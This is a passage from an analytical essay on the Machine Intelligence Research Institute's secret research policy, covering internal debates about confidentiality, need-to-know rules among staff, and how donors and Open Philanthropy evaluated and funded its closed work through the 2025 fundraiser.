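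It is less clear that her description fits MIRI. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the description might be fair to some people in the field but not to the institute. MIRI had published its general strategy in 2017, and the material it kept private was mostly technical research and a few sensitive strategic details, such as the act Yudkowsky had in mind.

There is some evidence that people elsewhere kept their forecasts private. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who were close collaborators of Open Philanthropy or treated by it as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take early AGI seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. This resembles what Taylor described, though it concerns people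 close to MIRI's largest funder, not MIRI itself.

The MIRI employee defended some secrecy about forecasts. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together, explaining this may lead somebody to combine them. The researcher may also have five reasons for keeping quiet but be able to state only three, and others will then take those three for the whole argument. Another defender of secrecy thought that even a general strategy can reveal technical facts. When the United States justified the Space Shuttle with implausible savings, the Soviet Union assumed it had a hidden purpose and built a copy. If the Shuttle had had a hidden purpose, the Soviets might have discovered it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

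Opponents of secrecy answered that researchers could publish the probabilities they assign to different dates and say how much of their reasoning they are withholding. Somebody who thinks a subject is too dangerous to discuss could also explain why to a third person whom both sides trust, and that person could tell everyone else how serious the danger is. The MIRI employee doubted that anyone was so widely trusted. One opponent replied that each pair of people needed only one person they both trusted. MIRI could have tried using such intermediaries for its closed research.

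### Secrecy among colleagues

Another objection is that secrecy inside an organisation keeps staff from using what their colleagues know. Taylor later reported that MIRI staff were not to ask one another about their projects, which provoked an argument on this point in 2021. One commenter said the rule "seems nuts". He could see why nobody should post ideas for building an AGI on the public internet. But he said MIRI's staff presumably understood the danger, and needed to talk to each other without asking an executive for permission if they were to have any advantage over the rest of the world.

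Others replied that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies routinely tell staff only what they need to know. Even trustworthy people sometimes make mistakes, and the damage is smaller if each of them knows less. An organisation may also need such rules before it has anything dangerous to hide, because by the time it realises that a piece of information is dangerous, too many people may already know it. The first commenter thanked one of those who replied for the explanation and admitted that he had not thought much about how organisations work.

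These are reasonable defences of rules like the ones Taylor remembered, but they fit poorly with MIRI's argument for secrecy. MIRI wanted to keep results from the public partly so that researchers could share ideas with colleagues before deciding whether the ideas were dangerous. If researchers could not ask what their colleagues were working on, they lost much of that benefit. Taylor left in 2017, before MIRI announced its policy, so the rules may have changed.

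One participant thought that intelligence agencies would break in and take the work if they learned that MIRI was close to building an AGI. But the participant doubted MIRI could get that far, since researchers who did not talk to each other were unlikely to move faster than DeepMind.

### How funders decided without seeing the work

Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research hard to judge even when it was public. When it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, Open Philanthropy recalled that it had made a $500,000 grant in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. It had not been convinced that MIRI's approach was better than others, and had struggled to evaluate the work's technical quality. Daniel Dewey, who led its grants for technical AI safety, put the chance that MIRI's main line of mathematical research would be very helpful at about 10%. People who followed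 the decision remembered that a published result on assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support.

After 2018 MIRI could no longer use most of its new work to persuade a sceptical funder in this way, but it continued to receive grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years, awarded three months after the nondisclosure announcement. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750. It saw the advantages and disadvantages of supporting MIRI much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. This doesn't show what the committee's members knew about the closed research.

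MIRI had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, yet its spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019 and slightly over $7.4 million in 2020. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. Large funders were evidently willing to support people they trusted, but smaller donors who did not know those people had much less information for judging MIRI's work.

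One such donor had published a long review of AI safety charities every December since 2016, comparing what each organisation produced with what it spent. In 2018 he wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, apart from a few pieces. He accepted that secrecy might be necessary, and did not want charities to reveal dangerous ideas to attract donations. But he thought MIRI might also have published so little because it had failed to produce anything, enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or was doing something bad and did not want to get caught.

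He considered several ways around the problem. Donors could support only researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but he did not think MIRI's staff met that standard, or that many other organisations' staff did. Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, though he knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Employees might also expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous research.

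The reviewer had given to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. In 2018 he stopped, writing that he could not donate "in good faith" without more disclosure. He also thought MIRI already had a large budget and ample reserves. He wrote his decision in a simple code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2019 he repeated his concerns and added that talented groups have often spent years in isolation on pointless research.

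A reader of the 2019 review thought the reviewer's worry was misplaced, because publication had protected donors less than he supposed. The reader argued that few people had checked MIRI's work when it was open, and that those who did, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. Another commenter, whose research MIRI funded, thought donors could judge an organisation by what it published. But donors who did so would have assigned no value to the closed programme, which was MIRI's largest focus.

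The first reader put more weight on the institute's own annual reports, and was glad that MIRI had admitted slower progress than expected. Without such reports, he feared learning years later that its staff had gradually realised the research was "doomed". The reviewer gave the admission little weight, because he thought charities' accounts of their own progress differed mostly according to how optimistic the charities were or how aggressively they sold themselves. The reader's judgement proved better, since MIRI abandoned the programme a year later and its modest 2019 report had been a real warning. MIRI's statements about its closed work were informative in this case, but this became clear only because MIRI itself later confirmed them.

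### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI's claims remained difficult to check after the research programme ended. When MIRI asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for money in 2025, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and its budget for the past several years. He suggested that even if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours they had taken, what kind of projects they were and whether they were still active.

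A MIRI employee replied that people made a little too much of the secrecy. He said MIRI had kept research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but chose not to publish complete lists of outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. He repeated a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can show the value of their work within an hour, and that he was on a salary because he could not. He added that some donors were content with this approach, and that those who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give elsewhere.

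The commenter did not accept that flexibility kept MIRI from accounting for its past work. He argued that other charities also changed direction and ran unusual projects, but still had to tell donors which ones had worked. He asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, which had been reasonable failures, and what they showed about the team's competence.

The employee, giving his own opinion, named the theoretical research team and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as clear successes. He also mentioned a large research push in 2020 and 2021, which he thought had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He said the chances of success that MIRI's staff gave to projects seemed to be about right on average. MIRI could have supported that last claim by publishing old forecasts and their results, without describing the projects.

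He answered candidly, but if secrecy was not the main reason donors lacked records, then fear of helping AGI developers cannot excuse their absence. A budget divided by project, or even a count of staff hours, would have helped outsiders judge whether MIRI's closed work was research on foundations or an attempt to build something larger, and would have given little help to anyone building an AI.

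### What outside access could have added

MIRI could have kept its research closed and still let an outsider read it and publish an opinion. The charity reviewer had wanted major donors to do this, and Taylor's side had proposed a go-between whom both sides trusted. No outsider seems to have published such an opinion, so donors had to decide whether to believe Soares's reports on how the closed research was going.

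Even an outsider with access would have seen only what MIRI chose to show, and might have hesitated to criticise it too harshly while depending on its cooperation. MIRI was also trying to become less confused about intelligence, and its private notes might have been as hard for an outsider to judge as its published papers had been for Open Philanthropy.

But the accusations against MIRI mostly concern simpler questions, such as whether it was trying to build an AGI and what it planned to do with one if it succeeded. An outsider with access could have answered these without understanding the theory, by reading the project plans and looking at what the engineers were building. He could then have published the answers without revealing any technical ideas.
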